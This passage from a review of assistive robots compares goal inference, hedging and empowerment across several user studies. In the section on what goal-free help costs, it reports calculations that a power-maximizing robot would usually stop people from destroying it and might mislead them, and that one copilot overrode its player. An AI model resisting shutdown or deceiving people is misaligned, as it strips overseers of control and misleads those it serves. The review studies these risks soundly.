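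When β is below a set threshold for every goal on the list, the robot concludes that the user's goal is missing. In a workshop version of the paper, Zurek and colleagues describe how the robot then asks the user to demonstrate the new task a few times without assistance. A neural network learns a cost function by lowering the cost of the demonstrated paths and raising the cost of paths that its current version would choose. The robot adds this cost function to its list and can recognize the task next time.

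### The 2021 case study and user study

Zurek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that people steered with a keyboard. The arm had two candidate goals. In one task the user wanted to reach one of them, in another to reach a place that was not a candidate, and in the third to pour out a cup at a place that was not a candidate.

For the case study, they first gave the robot an ideal path to the unlisted place and compared three ways of setting its share of control. One rule depended on the belief in the leading goal. With two goals, this rule equals the gap between their probabilities, which earlier kept a blending robot from acting on a tie. It failed here because belief in one listed goal quickly went to 1, which would have given the robot full control. A rule based on distance also failed, since the path passed near a listed goal and the robot steered toward it. The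 third rule used β, which stayed low enough for both goals that the user kept full control.

Eleven people, most with a technical background, then took part in the user study. They worked without help, with distance-based blending, and with the new method. The researchers counted key presses and measured how far each path strayed from a reference path they had shown the participant.

When the goal was on the list, the new method did about as well as blending, and it required fewer key presses (p < 0.0001) and produced smaller errors (p = 0.0013) than no help. When the goal was missing, it beat blending on key presses (p = 0.0005) and errors (p = 0.005), and its key presses were within about 4% of those without help. So until the robot learns the new goal, the method avoids the loss from wrong help but doesn't help the user. For both unlisted tasks, participants gave poor ratings to every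 condition except the new method after learning.

After participants gave five demonstrations of each unlisted task, the robot's help reduced key presses for reaching the new place, but not errors. In the harder pouring task, the help reduced key presses and made movement smoother than when participants steered alone. Blending had also produced smooth movement in the pouring task, but only because the robot carried people to the wrong place and kept them from pouring, so smoothness alone doesn't show that the help worked.

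Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very clumsy user who wants a listed goal could look like someone doing something new, and that a simulator does not reproduce the difficulty of steering a real arm. The test can also miss an unlisted goal that lies close to a listed one. In the earlier example with goals at (10, 3) and (10, −3), a user who heads straight for an unlisted object at (10, 0) has added only 0.39 cm to the best path to either listed goal by the halfway point, and 2.56 cm on arrival. An assistant could have taken a large share of control before the misfit became visible. Belsare and colleagues' task has this layout, with the target between two known objects.

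### Giving the user more options

An assistant can also help without any list of goals, by increasing the user's *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the quantity in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it for a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

A is the person's next sequence of actions and S_T is the state T steps later. I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits the actions reveal about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If each sequence of actions determines the resulting state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. If chance decides the result, empowerment is low even when many states are possible.

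Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. With every door shut, the person can be in only one place, or zero bits. Opening B gives them two possible places, or 1 bit, and also opening C gives them three, or 1.58 bits. Opening A or D after that adds nothing. The robot therefore opens B and C, and the person can go through C without the robot knowing that was their goal.

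The first test was a simulation on a grid. Heavy blocks trapped a person who moved straight toward a goal. The assistant could move the blocks but did not see the goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials in each condition and counted a trial as failed if the person had not arrived after 1,000 steps. The table shows the success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

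| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the center |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from every space on the grid | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

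Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence. Listing every space as a candidate did not prevent this, even though the list then always included the true goal.

When the list is short and includes the user's goal, however, inference is nearly twice as fast as help through empowerment from the center. The better choice depends on how often the goal is missing and how many extra steps a failure takes. If a failure takes 20 steps more than help through empowerment, then with the figures for the center, inferring from two candidates is faster on average when the goal is missing in fewer than about 21% of cases. If a failure takes 100 steps more, the limit is about 5%.

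In the second test, 20 people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They shared the controls with a copilot, a learning program that received the spacecraft's state and the player's last 20 inputs but not the location of the flags. One version of the copilot learned only from the game's rewards, and the other also received a small bonus for empowerment. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during play, so Du and colleagues estimated it by trying ten random action sequences from each state and measuring how widely the final positions varied.

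Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). They agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also reported a greater sense of control with it (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The empowerment copilot had learned to slow and steady the spacecraft, which helps at any landing site. The other copilot had no explicit list of goals or belief about which one the player had, so the comparison does not show that empowerment works better than goal inference with real people.

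### A code assistant that stops at the user's decisions

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to a language model that suggests code while a person types. They criticize existing assistants for committing prematurely. The assistant suggests a long block of code, and the user accepts it and then has to repair the one part that rests on a wrong assumption.

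Their method, Empower, trains the assistant to write only what is easy to predict. When the next piece of code is obvious, the person's choice carries little information, so they lose little by leaving it to the assistant. Training cuts each finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation is. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.

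Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 98% and 60%, each given the text before it. The running product is 95%, 86%, 84% and 50%, so with a threshold of 80%, the assistant writes the first three pieces and leaves the fourth to the user. A hedging arm similarly moves forward while that helps it reach every bite the user might want, and stops where the routes split, but Empower doesn't need a list of the user's possible goals.

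The unpredictability of the next piece of text is only loosely linked to the user's empowerment. Ellis and colleagues use it as an upper bound on empowerment and estimate it from a single example. A variable name can be hard to predict but matter little, and the assistant would still stop there.

In a double-blind study, eighteen people each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. Both assistants used the same small language model. One was trained with Empower, and the other had no Empower training and was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens (short pieces of text).

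| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference (p = 0.015), acceptance (p = 0.0002) and deletions (p = 0.012) were statistically significant. Participants also judged Empower's suggestions more relevant, by 61% to 39%, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

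These figures suggest that people liked Empower mainly because it interrupted them less. It showed each person about 9,000 characters of suggestions, while the untrained model showed about 27,000. People accepted a larger share of Empower's suggestions but fewer in total, about 17 per person compared with 21 for the untrained model (the number of suggestions times the acceptance rate). The drop in deleted characters is hard to interpret because Empower's suggestions were only about half as long. Unless the accepted suggestions differed in length from the rest, people deleted a larger share of each one.

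Since the other assistant had no training, the study with people can't separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of training on code. Ellis and colleagues' simulations come closer to doing so. A larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems, and Empower beat assistants trained to write continuations of fixed or random length. The simulations used a threshold of about 80%, while the study with people used one of about 6%, which lets the assistant write far more before it stops. All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which Ellis and colleagues note often differ from everyday code in style and difficulty.

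### Human power as an objective

Empowerment counts the states a person could reach, but says nothing about whether the person would manage to reach the one they wanted. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace it with a measure based on goals:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all goals the person might have, and V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it, given how people actually behave. The assistant forms no belief about which goal the person has. Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2, which favors reliable options. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. A person with four possible goals, each achievable half the time, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

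This changes how many options an assistant should offer. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, model a person who sometimes picks the wrong item from a menu, especially a long one. If the person picks the intended item from a two-item menu 88% of the time, the best menu has about six items, and they pick correctly from it 60% of the time. With 20 items, they would pick correctly only 28% of the time, and their power would fall from 1.09 to 0.65 bits. An assistant that maximized the older measure would offer as many items as possible.

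The same objective sometimes leads an assistant to ask for confirmation. If people give a wrong order 10% of the time and a delay does them little harm, the best policy in Heitzig and Potham's example is to ask once and then obey. These results come from calculations on small models of a person and a robot, not from experiments.

The 2026 version still uses a set of goals, but it requires that every possible state of the world satisfy at least one of them, so the set covers whatever state the user wants to reach. Someone must also decide how finely to divide the world into states and goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that a poor choice, or a poor model of human behavior, could make the assistant overestimate how much power it gives people.

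### What help without a goal costs

An assistant that values all options equally spends effort on ones the user does not want. In the door example, opening B first adds as much empowerment as opening C first, even if the person is already walking toward C. The delay from opening unwanted doors first is small with two useful doors and grows with the number of useful doors.

Reaching a goal can also reduce empowerment, because it closes off the alternatives. Du and colleagues found that when they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight in *Lunar Lander*, the copilot overrode the player and kept the spacecraft hovering. More seriously, Heitzig and Potham calculate that their robot would in most cases prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help, though it would usually let them pause it. They also expect it might mislead people about one another's behavior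 when false beliefs would help those people achieve more.

An assistant that gives the user more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (*When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, 2025) simulated grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment and compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even with the same layout, and a more capable assistant did not always do more harm.

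Heitzig and Potham's 2026 objective includes everyone affected and protects those with the least power. At one setting of its inequality parameter, the loss of one person's last bit of choice outweighs any gain to three others who started with one bit each. Yang and colleagues' assistant had no such term in its objective.

An assistant can combine goal inference with empowerment. Du and colleagues observe that the trapped person in their grid failed only because the assistant kept a block on the goal, and that switching to empowerment at that point would have moved the block. Heitzig and Potham propose, but have not tested, a continuous version in which the assistant weights each possible goal by how likely it currently thinks that goal is, instead of counting all goals equally. If it were 90% sure that the person wanted to go through door C, such an assistant would open C first and then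 B, in case it was wrong.

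## Commitment and hedging compared on a shared robot arm

Javdani and colleagues ran two experiments in which people steered a robot arm, sometimes with a hedging assistant and sometimes with a blending one. Hedging was faster and needed less input in both experiments. The ratings were less consistent, with people leaning toward blending when grasping an object but not when spearing food with a fork.

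### Grasping an object

For the 2015 study, Javdani and colleagues recruited nine men and one woman, who all had robotics experience but had never used the system. A canteen, a block and a glass stood on a table in random order. The participant moved the robot's hand horizontally with the right joystick and vertically with the left, and closed it with a button. Neither joystick turned the hand.

Each participant picked up every object once with each assistant, for a total of 60 recorded trials. Half the participants did all their blending trials first. Before the recorded trials, all participants steered the arm without help, grasped each object once with each assistant, and practised more if they wanted to. The experimenters called the assistants "method1" and "method2" and explained neither. Participants could still tell them apart as soon as a trial began, because only the hedging arm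 helped from the starting position.

Both assistants used the same goal predictor, so the comparison is of how they acted on its predictions. The blending assistant based its confidence on the distance to the nearest target, as in the 2012 study of timid and aggressive help. The hedging assistant used hindsight optimization, with a penalty for departing from the user's command.

Participants grasped objects faster with hedging (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021). The time saved was largest in the trials that took longest with blending. Some of that pattern would appear by chance, since a blending trial that happens to go badly takes a long time and so differs more from its hedging counterpart.

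Each assistant had two failed grasps, one because the participant closed the hand too early and one because the participant knocked the object over. The experimenters discarded and repeated these trials, so the recorded times do not include time lost to failures. Unlike Dragan and Srinivasa, they did not stage wrong predictions. The study therefore measures how fast people are when things go well, and gives little evidence of how much harm a wrong commitment does.

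Participants noticed that hedging was faster, but they did not like it more. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending 4.90 out of 7 on average and hedging 4.10. When asked which they preferred, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hedging) with 4 as neutral, they averaged 2.90. Neither result was statistically significant. With ten participants, the 2.90 average is about two standard errors from neutral, which suggests a preference for blending but does not establish one.

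The clearest difference in the ratings was that participants felt more in control with blending. Javdani (2017), a preprint covering this study and the feeding study, gives p = 0.007 for this difference. Ratings of the two assistants were much closer on whether the robot did what participants wanted. Some participants apparently found the hedging arm's movements acceptable even though they did not feel they were making them. One said they had become a little faster with hedging after practice, but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

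These ratings surprised Javdani and colleagues because earlier studies, including the one from 2012, had found that people accept a loss of control to finish faster. When earlier participants had chosen control, the two options had taken about equally long, unlike in this study.

### Letting the robot work, or fighting it

The recorded movements show that people with different preferences used the hedging arm in different ways. One participant who preferred it let the robot do most of the moving and pushed only to correct it toward the right object. This participant gave no input in one direction in any of the three hedging trials, because all three objects lay that way and the robot was already moving there.

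A participant who preferred blending often pushed against the hedging arm. Javdani and colleagues calculated how the robot would have moved if it had known the participant's goal from the start, and this movement also sometimes opposed the participant's input. At least some of the conflict was therefore about how to reach the object, not which object to reach.

Such a conflict can arise because the arm's cost function includes only the distance to the target, so the robot heads straight for the object. Suppose a participant wants to lift the hand before moving forward, to avoid knocking over the glass. If the robot adds 2 cm per second of forward movement and the participant pulls back at 1 cm per second, the hand still moves forward at 1 cm per second. A blending arm would have moved back if it was still too far from the target for a confident prediction. A cost function that included collisions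 might help this participant, but a better goal predictor would not.

Even so, the participant who fought the hedging arm finished sooner with it than with blending. People are not necessarily slower with an assistant they dislike, so a designer who measures only time would miss the conflict.

Ratings may change with experience. One participant disliked hedging at first, came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved, and thought more practice might strengthen that preference. Others complained of having to compensate for unexpected movements. Most participants had only a handful of grasps with each assistant, and nobody had explained the robot's behavior to them, so the ratings reflect first impressions. Javdani and colleagues suggest that an explanation, more training, or a cost function fitted to the individual user could each change the ratings.

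The participant who let the robot work also violated the method's assumption that every input comes from a user steering alone. Pushing only to correct the robot is still informative, because the corrections point toward the right object. Not pushing at all is harder to interpret, and it later turned out to matter.

### Spearing a bite of food

The feeding study was larger, and its task was harder for participants. Javdani's team recruited 23 people to spear one of three bites on a plate with a fork held by a robot arm. They used direct teleoperation, blending, hedging and a fully autonomous mode. Users had to switch joystick modes to go from moving the fork to turning it, and the researchers recorded the number of switches along with success, time and joystick input.

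*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2018), the journal version, reports that hedging reached goals faster than predict-then-act assistance and needed less input from the user. In the Javdani preprint, blending, the predict-then-act method, was slower because it gave help only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence at which help began. With hedging, the whole task of getting the fork to the bite took 18.5 seconds on average, almost 11 seconds less than blending took to start helping.

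Blending still had some effect on steering effort. The preprint gives two p-values for the difference in joystick input between blending and direct teleoperation, 0.026 in its text and 0.004 in its table, both below the usual threshold of 0.05.

This study did not find the earlier lean toward blending, though participants again felt less in control with hedging. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), summarizing the combined evidence in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, write that blending gives users more control and that users prefer it in simple tasks.

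The tasks differed in when the hard part came. In grasping, two joysticks covered all three directions of movement, so participants could quickly get the hand near an object by themselves and lost little by having no help until then. In feeding, the user first had to turn the fork to point it at the food, which is slow and tedious with a joystick that needs mode switches. At that stage the fork was still far from every bite, and the user's inputs gave almost no indication of which one they wanted. By the time a blending assistant could be confident of the goal, the user had already done the turning, which was where they most needed help.

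The hedging arm did not need to know the goal to help turn the fork, because the fork has to point the same way for all three bites. The table shows what different rules would do at the start of a trial, when each bite has a one-third probability of being the goal, with the bites placed where the carrot, potato and bread were in the earlier example.

| Rule for helping | Turning the fork | Moving toward the plate |
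|---|---|---|
| Blending, confidence from distance, fork still far away | No help | No help |
| Blending, share of control set by the gap between the top two beliefs | No help | No help |
| Hedging | Full strength | 80% of full strength |

The 80% comes from adding the three pulls, which point partly in different directions. For the turn there is nothing to cancel.

### Wrong help and missing help

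Blending can fail by helping toward the wrong goal or by not helping at all. In the 2012 study, almost all of the lost time came from aggressive help toward the wrong object. Hedging beat blending in the feeding study, but there the blending robot lost time by waiting. That result is mainly evidence of the second kind of failure, and it doesn't show that the robot often moved the fork to the wrong bite.

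The distinction matters because raising the confidence threshold, the usual remedy for wrong commitments, would have delayed blending even further in the feeding task.

The break-even rule suggests a better remedy, because it allows a higher chance of error where a wrong commitment loses less. A wrong guess loses nothing while the fork is turning, because the carrot and the potato need the same turn. The allowed chance of error is then 100%, so the assistant should help with the turn at once, whichever food it predicts. For the last few centimeters sideways, the loss is large and the assistant should wait for better evidence. It can't do both with a single confidence score for the whole movement. A blending assistant could get much of hedging's advantage in this task by keeping separate thresholds for turning, moving forward and moving sideways.

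Hedging gained so much because the task began with a long, difficult stretch that all the goals shared, which limits how well the result applies to other tasks. If the user could have turned the fork easily, or if each bite had needed a different angle, the blending arm would have lost less by waiting.

Hedging caused a problem of its own in the feeding study. The robot's estimate of a bite's location was sometimes slightly wrong. When the user then tried to move the fork to the food, the assistance pulled it back to the estimated location.

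The strength of this pull depends on the cost function, which makes the robot's help weaken in proportion to the fork's distance from the target once the fork is close. Suppose the robot adds up to 2 cm per second of movement, and this help starts to fade 4 cm from the target. If the robot estimates the carrot's position 1 cm too far to the left, it pulls the fork left at 0.5 cm per second when the fork is over the real carrot. The user has to hold the joystick to the right to keep the fork still, and when they let go, the fork drifts off the food.

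The robot may be certain, and right, that the user wants the carrot but have the wrong coordinates for it. More evidence about the user's goal doesn't correct this error, and neither does weighting by belief, which only protects the user from a wrong guess among the candidates. The error appears at the end of the movement, where the user needs to be most precise. An assistant could reduce its help when the user pushes against it close to the target, or treat a steady push there as a sign that it should adjust its estimate of the target's position.

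### When hedging sticks to the wrong goal

A study with ten or twenty people covers few arrangements of objects and few ways of steering. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore searched by computer for situations where the public version of the hindsight optimization code fails. They placed two or three bottles within an area of 25 by 20 cm in front of a simulated arm. A simulated user steered along a straight line to one of them, with five points on the line shifted sideways by up to 5 cm to imitate imprecise steering. They rated a scenario as worse the longer the arm took, up to a limit of 10 seconds.

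The search method, MAP-Elites, keeps a grid of scenarios sorted by how far apart the goals are and how imprecise the user is. It stores the slowest scenario found so far in each cell and makes new scenarios by slightly changing stored ones. After 10,000 scenarios with two bottles, it had filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random sampling, which mostly produces moderate distances and imprecision and so misses the extremes.

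The arm did well when the bottles were far apart and the simulated user steered accurately. It failed, as one would expect, when the bottles were close together and the user was imprecise. But it also failed when the user steered almost perfectly and one bottle stood directly behind the other. The arm approached the front bottle on its way to the back one and stopped there, although the user kept steering toward the back one.

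Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced the failure to two features that reinforce each other. The cost function assigns lower values to moments spent close to a goal, and the simulated user gave smaller inputs as the hand neared the next point on the line. They modeled the user this way because people in their pilot studies pushed hard to correct the robot and eased off when it took over.

An example with invented numbers shows how a push toward the right bottle can count as evidence for the wrong one. Suppose each moment far from the goal carries a penalty of 1, the hand is at the front bottle, and the user pushes toward the back bottle at a fifth of full speed. If the user wants the back bottle, the push incurs the penalty of 1 but makes progress worth only 0.2, a net loss of 0.8. If the user wants the front bottle, the hand is already there, so a small drift loses almost nothing. The exponential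 model therefore makes the gentle push about 2.2 times as likely if the user wants the front bottle. After three such pushes, the robot's belief in the wrong bottle rises from 50% to about 92%, and its pull toward that bottle cancels the user's weak push away.

A full-speed push is perfectly efficient if the user wants the back bottle and slightly inefficient if the user wants the front one, so it counts as evidence for the back bottle, the right goal. Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that the arm came free when the simulated user pushed as hard as possible. They conclude that a real user could always reach the goal eventually, but would have to "fight" the robot. When they removed the discount for being near a goal, the arm reached the right bottle in both failures they examined.

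Hedging does not keep an assistant from committing too early once its belief is overconfident. At a belief of 92%, the weighted sum is almost the same as helping with the leading goal alone. Counting user inputs instead of robot movements was meant to stop the robot from confirming its own guesses, but it did not, because the robot's help affected where the hand was when the user gave the next input, and the likelihood of an input depends on that position.

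Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest several fixes. A designer can make the distance at which the discount begins proportional to the spacing of the goals, penalize actions that lead to very high confidence in one goal, or allow for users changing their minds. The last fix keeps the model's confidence in any one goal from becoming extreme. If the model is 99.99% confident in the wrong bottle, and each corrective input is twice as likely if the user wants the right one, the user needs 14 inputs to bring the two bottles back to even odds. If the model always leaves at least a 2% probability for the other bottle, the user needs only six.

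The researchers searched for the worst cases, so their results don't measure how often a real user would meet them. They reproduced some of the scenarios on a real arm with a person at the joystick, so the scenarios are unlikely to be a quirk of the simulator. Objects standing behind one another are also common on real tables, and Dragan and Srinivasa had already found that their path-based predictor performed poorly with the same arrangement.

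Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran the same search on linear blending, in a scene with one goal and one obstacle. The blending arm hit the obstacle even with a nearly perfect user, when the user's path and the robot's path passed it on opposite sides, as Trautman had predicted. The hindsight optimization arm avoided it. This is weak evidence for hedging because there was only one goal, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis point out that hindsight optimization and aggressive blending are identical in that case. The test compared a robot that had 60% of the control with one that planned the whole movement and used the user's input only as evidence. A robot that had committed completely to the goal would have produced the same result.

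### Robot arms since 2022

Later experiments on robot arms mostly compare ways of mixing the user's command with the robot's, or compare assistance with no assistance. None of those described here repeats the comparison made in 2015 and 2017 with the same predictor, the same goals and a better-tuned blending rule.

*Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (Maeda, 2022) describes the design closest to hedging. It uses movement primitives, which are stored movements that return to their course after a disturbance. The robot runs one primitive for each hypothesis about what the user wants and treats the user's input as the disturbance. The arm yields to that input and then recovers, so no one has to choose a weight for the robot's share of control. In tasks with several goals and with moving obstacles, people performed about as well as with ordinary teleoperation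 while intervening less, often by more than 60%. This reduction in effort agrees with the Javdani studies. However, the study compared the design only with teleoperation, so it doesn't show whether a committing assistant would have reduced effort as much.

In *SAPS*, the way of sharing control with the highest success rate differed between simulation and a real robot. Participants also rated their workload from 0 to 100 for the joystick alone and for each of three ways of combining it with a pretrained model.

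| Reduction in workload compared with the joystick alone | Similarity | Blending | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 17.9 | −4.1 | 16.8 |
| Real robot | 12.6 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| First-place votes, real robot (of 13) | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In simulation, blending took slightly more work than steering alone. *SAPS* attributes this to one task in which the user had to keep steering against the model. Because each has a fixed half share of control, the user has to push harder than the model to move the arm their way. On the real robot, nobody ranked the joystick alone first, but only takeover ranked significantly above it (p = 0.037).

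In the grasping study, people gave up speed for the assistant that left them in charge, but the most popular rule in *SAPS* passes control back and forth. Both preferences would fit people who want to know at any moment who is steering, since a blending arm far from every object is also entirely under the user's control. This is a conjecture, and votes from thirteen people on three rules are too few to test it.

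*Assistron* (2026) identifies another reason linear blending can fail. Its robot model produces a distribution of possible movements, some of which may point in opposite directions, and linear blending mixes the user's command with a single movement drawn from that distribution. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose a movement 3 cm to the left or 3 cm to the right, and the user pushes 1 cm to the right. If the model produces the movement to the left, an even blend moves the arm 1 cm to the left, against the user. *Assistron* instead uses the command to shift the distribution before the robot picks a movement, so that the movement to the right becomes the likely one.

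Participants compared the method that used the whole distribution with linear blending and direct control by putting a grape into a drawer, twice with each method and without knowing which one they were using. Blending generally made the task more efficient, because the model could move several joints at once while the user steered only a few. Using the whole distribution gave more consistent help that was closer to what the user commanded. Unlike in the feeding study, a written instruction told the model the goal in advance, so the uncertainty was about how to carry it out. The argument against collapsing a distribution too early applies to both studies, but this test covered a single task.

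The system in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (October 2026) varies its help smoothly between direct teleoperation and full autonomy, depending on how certain it is of the operator's goal. It infers the goal from the operator's gaze and the arm's motion, and it measures uncertainty by the entropy of its belief over possible goals, which is highest when all goals are equally likely. Compared with two other shared-autonomy methods, it cut object retrieval time by at least 61%, path length by 44% and user input by 60%, and participants reported a strong sense of control.

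Gains of this size suggest that a well-tuned rule for adjusting help can help a lot, and that speed and felt control need not conflict. They don't show that such a rule would have done best in the feeding task. If the rule leaves the user to steer alone when entropy is high, the user would again have to turn the fork without help while the three bites were equally likely. Gaze might shorten that period, but in Aronson and Admoni's study with two cups, it did so in fewer than half of the trials that combined it with the joystick.

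## Commitment and hedging compared when the assistant works alongside the user

When a user and a robot steer the same arm, a wrong guess moves the arm away from the object the user wants, and the user can't get on with the task until the arm comes back. An assistant with its own body doesn't hold the user up in this way. If a kitchen robot walks to the wrong cupboard, the user can go on laying the table, so the mistake mostly wastes the robot's time. But unlike a shared arm, the robot can reach for the same thing as the user at the same moment, stand in front of a drawer the user needs, or leave a bowl where the user has to search for it.

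*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier findings on how people react to a robot moving near them. Arai and colleagues found that people felt high mental strain when a robot moved too close or too quickly. Lasota and Shah found that when a robot planned its movements to avoid the space a person was about to use, the pair finished sooner and the person felt safer and more satisfied.

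### Predicting a goal in order to avoid it

On a shared arm, the robot predicts the user's goal so that it can pursue the same one. A robot that works beside someone often needs the prediction for the opposite reason. Javdani and colleagues give the user and the robot a set of goals each, and they list the pairs that can't happen at the same time, such as both working on the same box. For every goal g that the user may have, the robot's cost-to-go is that of the cheapest goal still open to it:

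V_g(x) = min V_r(x), over the robot goals r that don't clash with g

The robot then weights these costs by its belief, as in hindsight optimization, and moves in the direction that lowers the total fastest.

Suppose four boxes stand in a row, 20 cm apart. The robot's hand is 40 cm from the row and 2 cm right of its middle, so box 3 is nearest, followed by box 2. The user has moved toward the left end.

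| Box the user wants | Belief | Nearest box left for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 3 |
| 2 | 45% | 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 2 |
| 4 | 5% | 3 |

The pull toward box 3 has a weight of 95%, so the robot can start moving toward it without knowing whether the user wants box 1 or box 2. A robot that waited until one box reached 50% would stand still.

The same formula can also keep the robot from committing to a box. If the user is 45% likely to choose box 2 and 45% likely to choose box 3, the pull toward box 3 gets 55% of the weight and the pull toward box 2 gets 45%, so the hand moves forward but hardly sideways. Box 4 would clash with the user's choice only 5% of the time and is just 8 cm farther away than box 3, but the formula gives it no weight because hindsight optimization treats the user's choice as about to become clear.

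Hindsight optimization never acts to gain information. Javdani and colleagues argue that it loses nothing by this here, because in their model the user and the robot affect separate parts of the scene, so the robot's movements cannot reveal the user's goal. But real people get out of a robot's way. Someone who meant to start with box 3 may turn to box 1 because the robot has arrived at box 3, and the robot would then treat the change as evidence that the person had wanted box 1 all along.

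### The gift-wrapping study

Javdani and colleagues tested the method with HERB, the robot from the 2012 study of timid and aggressive help. Four boxes stood in a row between the robot and the participant, each with a ribbon under it. The participant had to tie a bow around every box, and the robot had to stamp every box with a marker, in any order. Nobody told participants to avoid the robot, but its hand made it hard to tie a bow on the box it was stamping.

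The researchers recruited 28 people and analyzed data from 26, excluding two who had not followed directions. Each participant wrapped the boxes once with each of three controllers. One controller stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. The committing controller predicted the participant's box until its confidence reached 50%, then chose a different box and stamped it without watching the participant further. The hedging controller kept updating its belief and its movement throughout.

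| | Fixed order | Committing | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's working time (seconds) | 46.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |
| Total time (seconds) | 58.6 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Participants with a collision, of 26 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Average rating without a collision (1 to 7) | 5.63 | 5.39 | 5.31 |
| Average rating with a collision (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.88 | none occurred |

A camera measured the distance between the robot's hand and the participant's, and any distance under 8 cm counted as a collision, even without contact. The camera lost track of five more participants, so the distance figures cover 21. The committing robot spent 0.44% of trial time in collision, about a quarter of a second per trial, and the hedging robot spent none (p = 0.027). The smallest distance reached in a trial did not differ significantly between the controllers.

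The hedging robot took significantly longer overall than either the committing robot or the robot with the fixed order. Participants spent less time waiting for the hedging robot than for the fixed-order robot (0.46 seconds against 1.62, p = 0.048), while the committing robot did not significantly reduce waiting. Participants' own working time varied a lot and did not differ significantly between the robots.

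### Why commitment was faster

The committing robot chose a box before it started to move, so it could use CHOMP, a planner that works out an efficient path for the whole movement in advance. The hedging robot had no single destination. It chose each small movement using a simple distance-based cost function and replanned when the participant's apparent goal changed, which Javdani and colleagues say slowed it down.

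The delay lengthened the total time because the robot was usually the last to finish. With hedging, the robot worked for 64.6 of the 65.9 seconds. With the fixed order, the robot took 18.2 seconds less, but the total fell by only 7.3 seconds because participants were still tying bows when it finished.

Waiting for a confident prediction also did less harm than it had on the shared arm. In the feeding study, users had to turn the fork by themselves while the blending robot waited, but in the gift-wrapping study, participants could tie bows while the robot waited. Waiting still added about 10 seconds to the robot's work compared with the fixed order, or 2.6 seconds per box.

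The committing robot finished 5.3 seconds sooner than the hedging robot but collided with 31% of participants, so hedging added about 17 seconds, summed across participants, for each participant it spared a collision. That is a small delay if the robot holds something sharp or heavy, but probably too long if its hand is soft and slow.

Each rating is the average of answers to eight questions about safety and teamwork. Participants gave lower ratings when a collision occurred (p = 0.018), but the controller made no significant difference beyond that (p = 0.733). Across all trials, the average rating was 5.08 for the fixed order, 5.23 for commitment and 5.31 for hedging. Hedging avoided every collision but raised the average rating only slightly. Collisions did not happen at random, and people who reached across the robot's path may have disliked working with it for other reasons, which would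 exaggerate the collision's apparent effect on ratings.

The study does not isolate the effect of hedging, because the two predicting robots differed in other ways too. The hedging robot used its whole belief about the participant's goal, kept watching, and moved in small steps, while the committing robot used a single predicted goal, stopped watching, and followed an optimized path. A committing robot that kept watching could have pulled back when the participant turned toward its box, and it might have avoided most of the collisions while keeping most of the speed.

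Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2012) compared the two approaches more directly, using a robot that had to avoid pedestrians. According to Javdani and colleagues, a planner that considered every destination a pedestrian might have did better than one that considered only the most likely destination. Hedging suits avoidance because a 30% chance that a pedestrian will step into the robot's path matters a great deal, even if the pedestrian's most likely path is clear.

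### Companions in games

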